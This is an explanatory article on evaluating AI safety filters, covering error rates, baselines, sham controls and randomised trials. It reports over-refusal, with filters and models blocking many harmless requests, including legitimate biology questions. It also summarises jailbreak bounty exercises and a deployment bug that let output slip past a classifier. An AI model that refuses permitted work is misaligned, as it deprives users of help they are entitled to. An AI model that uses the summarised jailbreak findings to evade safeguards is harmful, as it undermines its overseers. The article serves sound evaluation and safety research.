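# Designing independent, blind evaluations of AI safety filters: baselines, control groups and who should run the tests

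## What a safety filter does and what a test of it has to show

A safety filter is software that screens the requests going into an AI model, the answers coming out, or both. It blocks anything it classifies as harmful or flags it for review. Companies that offer chatbots use filters, which many people in the field call guardrails, against requests for help with such things as weapons and cyberattacks. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, describes the usual arrangement, in which the filter returns "allow" or "block" and the user receives a stock refusal in place of the model's answer after a block. The guarded system is the model together with its filter and every other active protection.

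### Kinds of filter, and two things that resemble one

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here harmful and harmless. An input classifier screens the request before it reaches the model. An output classifier screens the answer, sometimes while the model is still producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which combines the two by screening each stretch of the answer together with the request that led to it. To save money, one version first screens everything with a cheap classifier, which passes roughly a tenth of the traffic to a more expensive one. Some filters, called probes, are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input instead of text.

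Some filters are simple keyword lists. A moderation service is a classifier that one company runs and other companies' applications send their text to. A general language model can also be given a written policy and asked whether a text breaks it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 this way when it had to review conversations that its filters had not screened.

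A model can also refuse by itself, because its developer trained it to. A trained refusal and a filter's block may look identical to the user, but a test has to count them separately. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) does this by sorting every prompt into blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. In one configuration, the Jev filter blocked 24 harmless prompts and the model refused another three, so nearly all of the needless refusals came from the filter. Refusals can also be miscounted. The study's keyword-based detector recorded three baseline refusals of harmless prompts, but one was a normal answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

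Account-level controls depend on who is asking. Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules. It also sells one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme. The same request can therefore face different safeguards depending on the account, and a tester who does not record the account type cannot interpret the result.

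Developers stack these protections, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes as defence-in-depth. This is sensible, but it makes each layer's contribution harder to determine.

### Error rates and the decision threshold

A filter can make two kinds of error, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that watch AI systems for misbehaviour, gives them convenient names. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Write TP for harmful items blocked, FN for harmful items let through, FP for harmless items blocked and TN for harmless items let through. Then:

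- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)
- false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of blocked items that really were harmful
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus the miss rate
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single figure that is high only when precision and recall are both high

A filter can have perfect precision but very low recall if it is right whenever it fires but hardly ever fires. Both also vary by category. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study that sorted AI security incidents by type, one classifier's precision ranged from 93% in its best category to 13% in its worst.

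All of these rates depend on a reference that determines which items count as harmful, and the choice of reference can change what a rate means. Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations after each response. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the system identifies 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a costlier classifier flags. This figure measures agreement with the costlier classifier, so it excludes any harmful conversations that classifier missed.

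Most filters produce a score, and a decision threshold turns the score into a verdict. Guards built on language models often output only the word "safe" or "unsafe", but *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guardrail for Taiwanese usage, recovered a score from the probability the model gives that word. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and raises false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting. Researchers commonly fix the threshold by letting the filter flag a set share of ordinary conversations. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set this share at 1% on a public collection of chats, while Cunningham and colleagues used 0.1% on the same collection, so the two papers' miss rates are not directly comparable.

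How strict to make a safety filter is partly a business decision. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described conservatively tuned safeguards that triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% by August. In November the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and stated that the safeguards were equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That may be true, but the number of blocks falls both when a classifier improves and when someone loosens its threshold, and only a miss rate measured before and after the change can show which happened.

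### What happens when harm is rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The filter stops 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 95 / 10,094, or 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, the same filter blocks 95 harmful items and 1 harmless one. Its precision there is 99% and its F1 is 0.97, compared with an F1 of 0.02 on the live traffic. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because the filter labels 99.0% of the million requests correctly, while a filter that blocks nothing would score 99.99%.

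Overlooking this effect is the base-rate fallacy, and the effect is clear in real detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, its estimated precision was 0.4%. The detectors also flagged harmless items that resembled attacks more often than they flagged ordinary harmless items, so a report of precision should describe the harmless items tested as well as state the base rate.

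For a single kind of harm, 100 in a million may be on the high side, though nobody outside the companies can really know. One hint comes from the review of unfiltered contractor conversations. The Next Web reported that the prompted model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for biology, about nine per million. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. However, contractors are not the general public, and the count leaves out whatever the prompted model missed.

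When harm is this rare, whether people will tolerate a filter depends on its false alarm rate. If the example filter's rate were 0.05% instead of 1%, it would block about 500 harmless requests and its precision would rise to 16%. Anthropic claims to have reached roughly this range. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for the later system, which they ran on live traffic without letting it act on what it flagged. Anthropic made both measurements itself.

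### Three claims that a test may support

People who announce that a filter "works" may mean any of three things:

- the classification claim: the filter sorts items correctly into harmful and harmless
- the system claim: the guarded system does less harm than the same system without the filter
- the comparison claim: the filter does better than a comparator, meaning some alternative such as a rival filter, a keyword list or a prompted general model

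Evidence for the classification claim comes from labelled items. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* is a typical case. The company built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Together, these figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. Even if the set had held a thousand prompts, only about 270 would have been harmless, and zero errors in 270 is compatible with a true false alarm rate of around 1%, the rate that produced 10,000 wrongful blocks in the example above. When the classifier later ran on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about news from the Middle East.

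Even if the classification claim holds, the system claim does not follow. Suppose the model alone would refuse 95 of the 100 harmful requests and answer 5. If the filter catches the same 95 that the model refuses, the filter prevents nothing, because all five answers still go out. If the filter's five misses are all requests that the model refuses anyway, the filter prevents all of the harm. The miss rate is 5% in both cases. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the filter allows it and the model also produces harmful content, so they measure the rate of getting past the filter separately from the rate of success against the whole system.

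Karne found something close to the unfavourable case. He took 647 harmful requests, wrote each at three levels of explicitness with the same intent, and recorded which ones the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT would answer. It answered 12 in the bluntest wording and 340 in the least explicit. At a 1% false alarm rate, all four text filters he tested caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by factors of 1.1 to 6.4 for the least explicit wording. One of the four, WildGuard, had an AUROC of 0.96 on that wording, which most readers would consider excellent, yet it let through 177 of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt and answered when softer. Loosening the threshold narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The main results held on one other open model, but the size of the gap for commercial systems is still unknown. I see no reason for it to vanish there,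 because filter and model both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm.

Even a correct block can make the system worse. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) put filters in front of several models and compared each combination with the model alone. On one quality measure, the filtered systems scored far lower than the models alone, because the filter intercepted questions that the model would have refused carefully and with context, and returned a standard refusal instead. A good system result also doesn't prove that the filter classifies well, since a filter that blocks everything reduces harm to zero.

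The comparison claim needs its own evidence, and more of it than one might expect. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, people hired to attack the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against an older filter and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the older filter's rate, 226,000 attempts would turn up about four, and if the discoveries were independent, chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The two filters also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers did not expect this to matter much. The new filter may well be better, but these counts are weak evidence that it is. A more sophisticated method is also not necessarily better. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* includes a comparison in which only a simple detector based on word frequencies kept its precision above one half at a 2%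 attack rate. And a filter can rank first in a published comparison of classifiers without any test of the system claim.

### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, has proposed a procedure for judging protections against misuse. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* addresses it to the developers of the most advanced models:

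1. State the requirement that the safeguards have to meet, ideally with the kinds of attacker in view and the assumptions made.
2. Write a plan that lists the safeguards. These may be system safeguards, which stop a user who has access from getting harmful output; access safeguards, which keep threat actors out altogether; or maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time.
3. Gather and document evidence that they suffice, for example from attack exercises or from tests on fixed datasets.
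4. Plan regular reassessment, since new ways around the safeguards will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement.

The developer writes the requirement, the plan and the justification. At the evidence step, third parties either collect evidence themselves or assess what the developer collected. The institute also sees value in letting them criticise the justification at the end, and suggests publishing it, redacted if necessary. An outsider who joins only for the final review therefore works from evidence that someone else selected.

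The AI Security Institute's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, addresses what a safeguard score means for actual risk. It proposes measuring how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards and using that to model how many would give up. Because testing everything at once is often impractical, it also describes testing components separately and combining the results. Multiplying the components' failure rates, however, assumes that they fail independently. If a model answers 5% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5%, multiplying gives 0.25%, but the true figure is 5% if they fail on the same requests. Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same cases more often than independent failures would predict.

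### Who does what in a test

The filter developer builds or sells the filter, and the model provider supplies the model behind it. They may be the same company. The sponsor pays for the test, and the evaluator designs and runs it. The grader, a person or another model, decides whether an answer was harmful. The reader relies on the result, perhaps to decide whether to buy the filter or how to regulate it.

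In the nuclear case, Anthropic developed the filter, provided the model and ran the evaluation. The US National Nuclear Security Administration supplied the risk indicators and confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. This was a real outside check by subject experts, but Anthropic generated the test prompts and refined the classifier between rounds of feedback. An assessment described as "third party" is not necessarily independent, either. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes outsiders who test a safety conclusion by a different method from outsiders who lend a developer expertise or staff for its own assessment.

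A developer's own score leaves doubt even when everyone involved is honest, because the developer picks the harmful items, the harmless items, the threshold, the grader and the figure to announce. Sponsored research in other fields also gives reasons to worry about more than honest error. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 with a new classifier, the headline figure was that it blocked a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's protections, "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers one technique, which the developer already knew about when it built the classifier.

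## Baselines: running the same system without the filter

A claim that a filter blocked a jailbreak "in over 99% of cases" leaves open how many of those cases the model would have refused by itself. To find out, an evaluator sends the same requests to the guarded system and to the same system with the filter removed and nothing else changed. The run without the filter is the baseline run. If the harm rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, then:

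- filter's effect = harm rate in the baseline run − harm rate of the guarded system
- relative effect = filter's effect / harm rate in the baseline run

The filter's effect is measured in percentage points. Its relative effect is the share it removes of the harm that gets past the model's own refusals. The same reasoning applies whoever runs the test, though an outsider may struggle to get the filter switched off.

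### The arithmetic behind "98% safe"

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model without a filter, and the model answers 50. With the filter on, the system answers 20. The vendor advertises the system as "98% safe", which is true, but by the same measure the model was 95% safe without the filter. The filter cut harmful answers by 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points, which is 60% of the harmful answers the model gave without it.

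The vendor could also advertise how many requests the filter blocked, but that number would be even less informative. The filter must have blocked at least the 30 requests that the bare model answered and the guarded system didn't. It may also have blocked any number of the 950 that the model would have refused anyway. The block rate could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 98% while the filter's effect stayed the same.

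Some of the filter's effect might not come from recognising harm. A sham filter blocks requests at random or not at all. One that blocks a random 10% of requests would stop about 5 of the 50 harmful answers, an effect of half a percentage point, without examining any requests. A fair sham blocks as often as the real filter. If the fictional filter blocked 10% of the harmful requests, chance would account for about 5 of the 30 answers it removed. If it blocked 60% of them, a sham with the same rate would also remove about 30, and the filter would be no better than chance at picking out the requests the model would have answered.

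The evaluator can calculate this sham filter's expected effect without building it, by multiplying the real filter's block rate by the harm rate in the baseline run. But the evaluator has to build a working sham when people are trying to get past the filter, because they change their behaviour after a block.

### Counting blocks is not the same as counting harm prevented

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) provide real data for this calculation in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They put WildGuard, one of the text filters in Karne's study, in front of two open models and tested each with 100 harmful requests in each of two disguises. A blocked request never reached the model and received a fixed refusal text, so the researchers could count the filter's blocks exactly and the model's refusals separately. The filter blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the filter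 produced fewer than half of the refusals that a reader would normally credit to it.

The researchers stress that this share measures refusals, not harm prevented. Estimating harm prevented requires their baseline runs. The last column below applies the sham calculation to their figures.

| Model and disguise | Blocked by filter | Harmful answers, filter off | Harmful answers, filter on | Removed | Expected from random blocking |
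|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, first disguise | 28 | 57 | 48 | 9 | 16 |
| InternVL3, second disguise | 30 | 39 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| Pixtral, first disguise | 28 | 60 | 44 | 16 | 17 |
| Pixtral, second disguise | 30 | 51 | 31 | 20 | 15 |

Across the four rows, the filter removed 59 harmful answers, and random blocking at the same rate would have removed about 60. With 100 requests per row, the differences in individual rows could easily be noise. On undisguised text, WildGuard blocked far more harmful requests than harmless ones, so it doesn't simply block at random. But among these disguised harmful requests, it seems to have had no particular tendency to catch the ones the models would answer, which fits Karne's finding that filters mostly catch what the model already refuses.

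A guarded system can also score well when its filter does nothing. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests as images to InternVL3, guarded either by a filter that reads images or by one that reads only text. The image-reading filter blocked 99 requests, and the text filter blocked none because no image ever reached it. The guarded systems still had similar scores, with 100 and 91 requests refused or blocked, because InternVL3 refused 91 itself when the text filter failed. The difference between the filters was obvious with Pixtral, which is more willing to answer. Its harm rate on the image requests was 60% without a filter, 2% with the image-reading filter, and 59% and 61% with two text filters. A third model answered only 3% to 6% of the requests when unprotected, so even an excellent filter would have had almost no measurable effect.

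### Keeping everything else the same

It is easy to change something besides the filter by accident. In another arm of the WildGuard test, the researchers gave the filter the plain request behind each disguise, which no deployed filter would have. It then blocked 98 of 100 requests, and its apparent effect rose from 9–20 percentage points to 38–59. A different defence appeared to cut one model's harm rate by 63 points when it received the plain requests, but by only 3 when it received what an attacker would actually send.

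Even a careful evaluator can make this mistake. The original software for that defence has a single field for the prompt, so an evaluator who copies the software faithfully may fill that field with the wrong text. The researchers found the same hazard in other published code, but they found no published result that it had inflated. An evaluator should therefore log exactly what the filter received for each request.

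Results from the same set-up drifted by up to 10 points between data collections, so a baseline from last spring may be a poor match for a guarded run from this autumn. The safest arrangement is to alternate requests between the two arms on the same days. It also helps to run the baseline twice, since a model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time. Zhang and colleagues did this unintentionally, because one defence did nothing to requests without an image attached. Its "guarded" run on text was in effect a second baseline run, and it gave a harm rate of 68%, compared with 69% in the first.

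### Switching the model's refusals off as well

The baseline run measures what the filter adds to a model that already refuses. A buyer may also want to know what happens if an attacker defeats those refusals. A two-by-two design covers both cases by running the system with model refusals on or off and the filter on or off. Suppose that a version of the fictional model without refusals answers 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and that the filter reduces this to 270:

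| Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusals off | 900 | 270 |
| Model refusals on | 50 | 20 |

The same filter lowers the rate of harmful answers by 63 percentage points in the top row and by 3 in the bottom row. The first figure measures how much the filter helps if the model's own refusals fail, and the second measures the immediate gain to a customer who installs it. The two protections also overlap. The filter lets through 30% of harmful answers when it works alone, so if the two failed independently, it would let through 15 of the 50 in the bottom row. It actually lets through 20, because it is somewhat worse at catching the requests that the model is willing to answer.

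The order in which people add protections affects how much each one seems to contribute. Starting from 900 harmful answers, adding the refusals first removes 850, and the filter then removes another 30. If the filter goes in first, it removes 630 and the refusals 250. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a test that added guards in steps to an AI system that plans, researches and writes reports. The rate of successful defence rose from 32.4% to 45.1% with a guard on the input, to 48.4% with another on the plan, and to 53.7% with all the guards running. The input guard produced the largest gain, but it also went in first, when there was most left to catch. We could measure what the system would lose without it only by running the system with the input guard off and the others on.

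To switch refusals off, developers use a "helpful-only" model, trained to be useful but not to refuse. This baseline is valuable but can distort the comparison. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on Anthropic's first system of this name, the researchers ran a random 10% of the prompts from an attack exercise through several versions of the system. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them and the model with refusal training to about 14%. An input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

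The 2-point difference may understate the effect of refusal training, because 16% is oddly low for a model that hardly refuses anything. The researchers think the attackers had probably changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Many prompts would have been so watered down that even an answer from a model that didn't refuse wouldn't count as harmful. The comparison also has no condition with refusals off and the filter on, so it doesn't measure how the classifiers would perform if refusals failed altogether.

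A helpful-only model may also write differently from an ordinary model that an attacker has tricked. Anthropic trained its classifiers on harmful answers generated by a helpful-only model. An output filter trained this way could do unusually well when tested with a helpful-only model, because the answers resemble its training examples. The top row of a two-by-two table is therefore a rough estimate of what a filter can do alone, and it may be too high.

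### The same baseline on harmless requests

In the fictional example, a filter that blocks everything would remove all 50 harmful answers, while the real filter removes 30. Counting only removed harmful answers would therefore favor the filter that blocks everything, so a test also needs a baseline on harmless requests. Suppose that the bare model refuses 20 of 1,000 harmless requests and the guarded system refuses 32. Users would see 3.2% of harmless requests refused, of which the filter adds 12 refusals, or 1.2 percentage points. The filter's false alarm rate may still be 2.5%, if it blocked 25 harmless requests and the model would have refused 13 of them anyway.

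Two controls help calibrate the results. An always-block control refuses every request, and a never-block control runs the filter's software but lets every request through. If the never-block results differ from the baseline run, something other than blocking has changed, perhaps the way the software wraps the request. Selectivity is a convenient summary of the results. It is the share of harmful requests that a system stops minus the share of harmless requests it stops. Always blocking scores 0 (100% − 100%), never blocking also scores 0, and a sham filter that blocks at random scores 0 on average. A useful filter should score well above 0.

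Real filters can behave like always-block or never-block controls. On the Gemini models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the configuration with the best safety figure also refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests, which is close to always blocking. On images, the text filters acted as never-block controls, blocking none of 300 harmful and harmless requests.

Comparing the two runs on harmless requests can also reveal a change nobody intended to measure. In the report-writing system, the rate of needless refusals fell from 13.7% to 6.4% after the input guard was added. A guard that only blocks requests can't make a system refuse less, so either the guard also changed how the system handled the requests it let through, or the two runs differed in some other way.

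### *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*: when the provider did the work

In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) carried out six studies of biology assistants, separating the model provider's refusals from what an added filter did. Each request goes first to a commercial model. If the provider refuses, the filter receives nothing. Otherwise, the filter receives the model's draft answer and can allow it, add a warning, remove parts of it or refuse. Everything except allowing the answer counts as an intervention.

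Let P be 1 if the provider refused and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the filter intervened on a draft that reached it and 0 if not. The final outcome is I = P + (1 − P) × D. Averaging I separately over harmful and harmless requests splits the whole system's selectivity into the provider's selectivity and the amount the filter adds or subtracts. Because the filter can't undo a provider's refusal, the whole system turns away at least as many harmless requests as the provider does.

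In **Study 1**, Mahato ran 562 public test questions through four models and six filters. The study was exploratory, because Mahato chose the analysis after seeing the results. The provider refused 33.1% of legitimate biology questions sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none sent to Gemini 3.5 Flash or o4-mini. Mahato allowed interventions on at most 20% of legitimate questions, so both Claude systems failed before any filter acted. One filter, which scored only the answer's wording and format, intervened on 97.7% of legitimate questions. Another, which scored both the request and the answer, changed 37.3% of its decisions when Mahato disabled its detection of numbered steps, so it had been reacting largely to layout.

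An extension of this study includes what amounts to a sham filter. Mahato left the provider's refusals in place, counted the filter's interventions, and randomly reassigned the same number of interventions 10,000 times. When a Gemini model prompted to act as a moderator screened answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, its selectivity was 2.5 points, and more than a third of the random versions did at least as well. When it screened answers from o4-mini, its selectivity was 36.1 points, and only one random version in 10,000 matched it.

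Study 2 had a stricter design, with the rules fixed and timestamped before data collection. It paired each of two new models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each of three filters: a Claude moderator, a Gemini moderator and a rule-based filter that scores wording and layout. The tests used 213 ordinary biology tasks and 47 matched sets of prompts, each with a benign version and a "dual-use" version with possible harmful applications. A model-filter pair passed if Mahato could be statistically confident that it intervened on no more than 20% of the ordinary tasks and that its selectivity was above zero. For the study as a whole to succeed, two of the six pairs had to pass, and exactly two did, both with Opus 4.5.

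Someone who read only the final results would conclude that two filters worked. The table gives the breakdown for both, along with their Study 3 results. "Stopped" includes refusals by the provider.

| System with Claude Opus 4.5 | Risky requests stopped | Benign requests stopped | Selectivity | Added by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, provider alone | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | +55.3 | |
| Study 2, with rule-based filter | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | +55.3 | 0.0 |
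| Study 2, with Gemini moderator | 47 of 47 | 23 of 47 | +51.1 | −4.3 |
| Study 3, provider alone | 92 of 104 | 31 of 104 | +58.7 | |
| Study 3, with rule-based filter | 95 of 104 | 31 of 104 | +61.5 | +2.9 |
| Study 3, with Gemini moderator | 92 of 104 | 42 of 104 | +48.1 | −10.6 |

All 55.3 points in Study 2 came from the provider. The Gemini moderator's −4.3 came from output that the software couldn't parse, which counted against it under the rules. Every valid verdict it gave on Opus's answers was "allow", so it passed the test without one valid decision to intervene. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the provider refused nothing, the Gemini moderator added 6.4 points and the rule-based filter added 2.1, but neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

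The result on Opus doesn't prove that the filters were useless, since the provider had refused all 47 dual-use requests, leaving none for either filter to catch. The 55.3 points may include the effect of Anthropic's own filters as well as the model's refusals, because Mahato counted a provider refusal when the service returned an explicit signal that it had refused or filtered the request. Refusals that a model wrote in ordinary prose would not have been counted.

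**Study 3** tested the same two filters on Opus 4.5 with 104 new pairs of benign and adversarial requests. Twelve adversarial requests got past the provider. The rule-based filter caught three of them, and the Gemini moderator caught none. The moderator also returned unusable output on 11 benign requests, which counted as interventions. The provider alone refused 29.8% of benign requests, so both systems exceeded the 20% limit even without the filters' interventions.

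**Study 4** was meant to repeat the test with a model from another provider. The chosen model was unavailable and the fixed rules didn't allow a substitute, so the study produced no data.

**Studies 5 and 6** addressed whether an intervention removes dangerous content from an answer. Mahato had three AI graders make 7,200 judgements about edited answers. The graders identified the direction of a change correctly in 36% to 59% of cases. Mahato had required 90% in advance, and so makes no claims about content. In a further 8,640 judgements, graders did better when they assessed one criterion at a time and chose from ordered categories instead of giving a continuous score.

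Mahato acknowledges that the filters are diagnostic examples, not commercial products, that the labels come from public datasets without independent expert confirmation, and that the analysis separating provider from filter in Study 2 was added after the results were in. The pairs in Study 3 also derive from only 30 handwritten questions, so they are less varied than one would expect from their number. The safest conclusion is that testing the complete system credited two filters with selectivity that the provider had already supplied, an error that became visible only when the provider was examined alone.

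### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's experiment from early 2025 is the best-known case of a developer publishing an unfiltered baseline for its own classifier-based filter. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and ran them on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the filter. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and 4.4% of the time with it, so the filter reduced the success rate by 81.6 percentage points, or 95%.

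The size of the effect in points depends heavily on the choice of prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the researchers discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which raises the baseline. On the prompts from the attack exercise, where the ordinary model's harm rate was 14%, the classifiers reduced it by only 13.5 points, though the relative reduction was almost the same at 96%. The two tests used different versions of the classifiers, so the similarity may be partly luck. Anthropic also wrote the attacks, supplied the automated grader and chose the classifiers' thresholds to maximise detection on its own jailbreak data. A drop from 86% to 4.4% is still plausible, but an outsider with new attacks might well find a smaller one.

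The attack exercise had no unfiltered arm. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would extract detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 took part actively and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, with up to $15,000 on offer, and none succeeded. Anthropic used the helpful-only model just to set the standard for a harmful answer, which had to contain at least half as much relevant detail as that model would give. Nobody measured how long the same people would have needed to break Claude without the classifiers. The prototype they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so, like an always-block control, it was hard to break partly because it refused so much.

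The exercise revealed a fault that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. An error in the deployment software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text) after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

Anthropic then put a less restrictive version online for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak. In automated tests, this version had looked about as robust as the prototype.

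Cunningham and colleagues continued this work with four systems, which paid attackers tested. A "serious weakness" here means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Claude model behind it | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
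| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final system needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the earliest one did. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage version, 198,000 attempts would still reveal at most one serious weakness about half of the time. The bounties and questions also changed over time, and skilled attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

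The table has no row for any of these Claude models without a filter. The researchers again used an unprotected model only to set the standard for a harmful answer. The four filters protected three different models, so part of the decline could come from better refusals by the newer models. Running each model without a filter would have tested whether the researchers were right to discount this possibility.

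Their comparison of refusals has a similar weakness. They compare the final system's 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but only the 0.38% is an increase over an unfiltered baseline, and that increase was not statistically significant. Their rebuilt version of the 2025 system had a rate of 0.073%, so on the closest comparison available, refusals fell by about a third, not by a factor of seven.

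## Control groups of people: trials with simulated attackers and ordinary users

Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers because people react to being blocked. Someone whose request is blocked may reword it, try another company's model, look the answer up somewhere else or give up. A baseline run on fixed prompts misses these reactions, so it overstates a filter's effect if most people get through on their second try and understates it if a few blocks make people quit.

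Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, suspect that refusals can also drive people elsewhere. A refusal is easy to recognise as a safety measure, so a determined user may look for another way to get an answer. The novices in their study who were allowed to use AI could choose from several companies' models, so they could switch if one refused.

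### What random assignment adds to a baseline run

In a baseline run, the evaluator can send every request through both arms, one with the filter on and one with it off. Using the same people in both arms is harder, because a tester who has found an attack that works with the filter off will know what to try with it on. A trial therefore puts different people in each arm, and the result depends on how they are assigned. If volunteers could choose, the best attackers might all pick the harder system.

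With random assignment, chance alone decides which arm each person joins, so skill, patience, motivation and traits that nobody thought to measure balance out on average. Statisticians can also calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce. Random assignment only works if the arms stay separate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists influence between colleagues as a threat to a trial. If testers are likely to share tricks, it is better to assign whole teams to an arm, although this takes more people. The paper also sets a stricter standard of evidence than most fields use, accepting a new causal claim only at a significance level of 0.005.

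A human uplift study measures how much AI improves people's performance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. All but one of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised trials that compared people who had access to a language model with a control group. That comparison shows whether AI helps people do something. Testing whether a filter prevents that help requires a third arm, so that the trial can also compare people using the model with and without the filter.

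### A trial with three arms

Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 300 testers to three equal arms. The first arm has the internet and ordinary tools but no AI. The second also has the guarded system, and the third has the same system with the filter removed.

| Arm | Testers who complete the task, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No AI | 10 |
| Guarded system | 16 |
| Unguarded system | 40 |

Each pair of arms measures something different:

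- unguarded − no AI = 30 points, the help that the model gives without the filter
- unguarded − guarded = 24 points, the filter's effect on what people achieve
- guarded − no AI = 6 points, the help that still gets through

The filter removes 80% of the model's help. Without the unguarded arm, the evaluator would see only the 6 points and couldn't tell whether the filter was working well on a capable model or was useless on a model that had little help to give.

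A trial that is large enough to show that a filter works can easily be too small to show that the remaining risk is negligible. With 100 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the filter's effect runs from about 12 to 36 points, which excludes zero. The interval for the help that still gets through runs from about −3 to 15 points, which includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 16%, the evaluator would need about 490 people in each arm.

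If the evaluator uses a helpful-only model in the unguarded arm, the 24 points will measure all the protections together.

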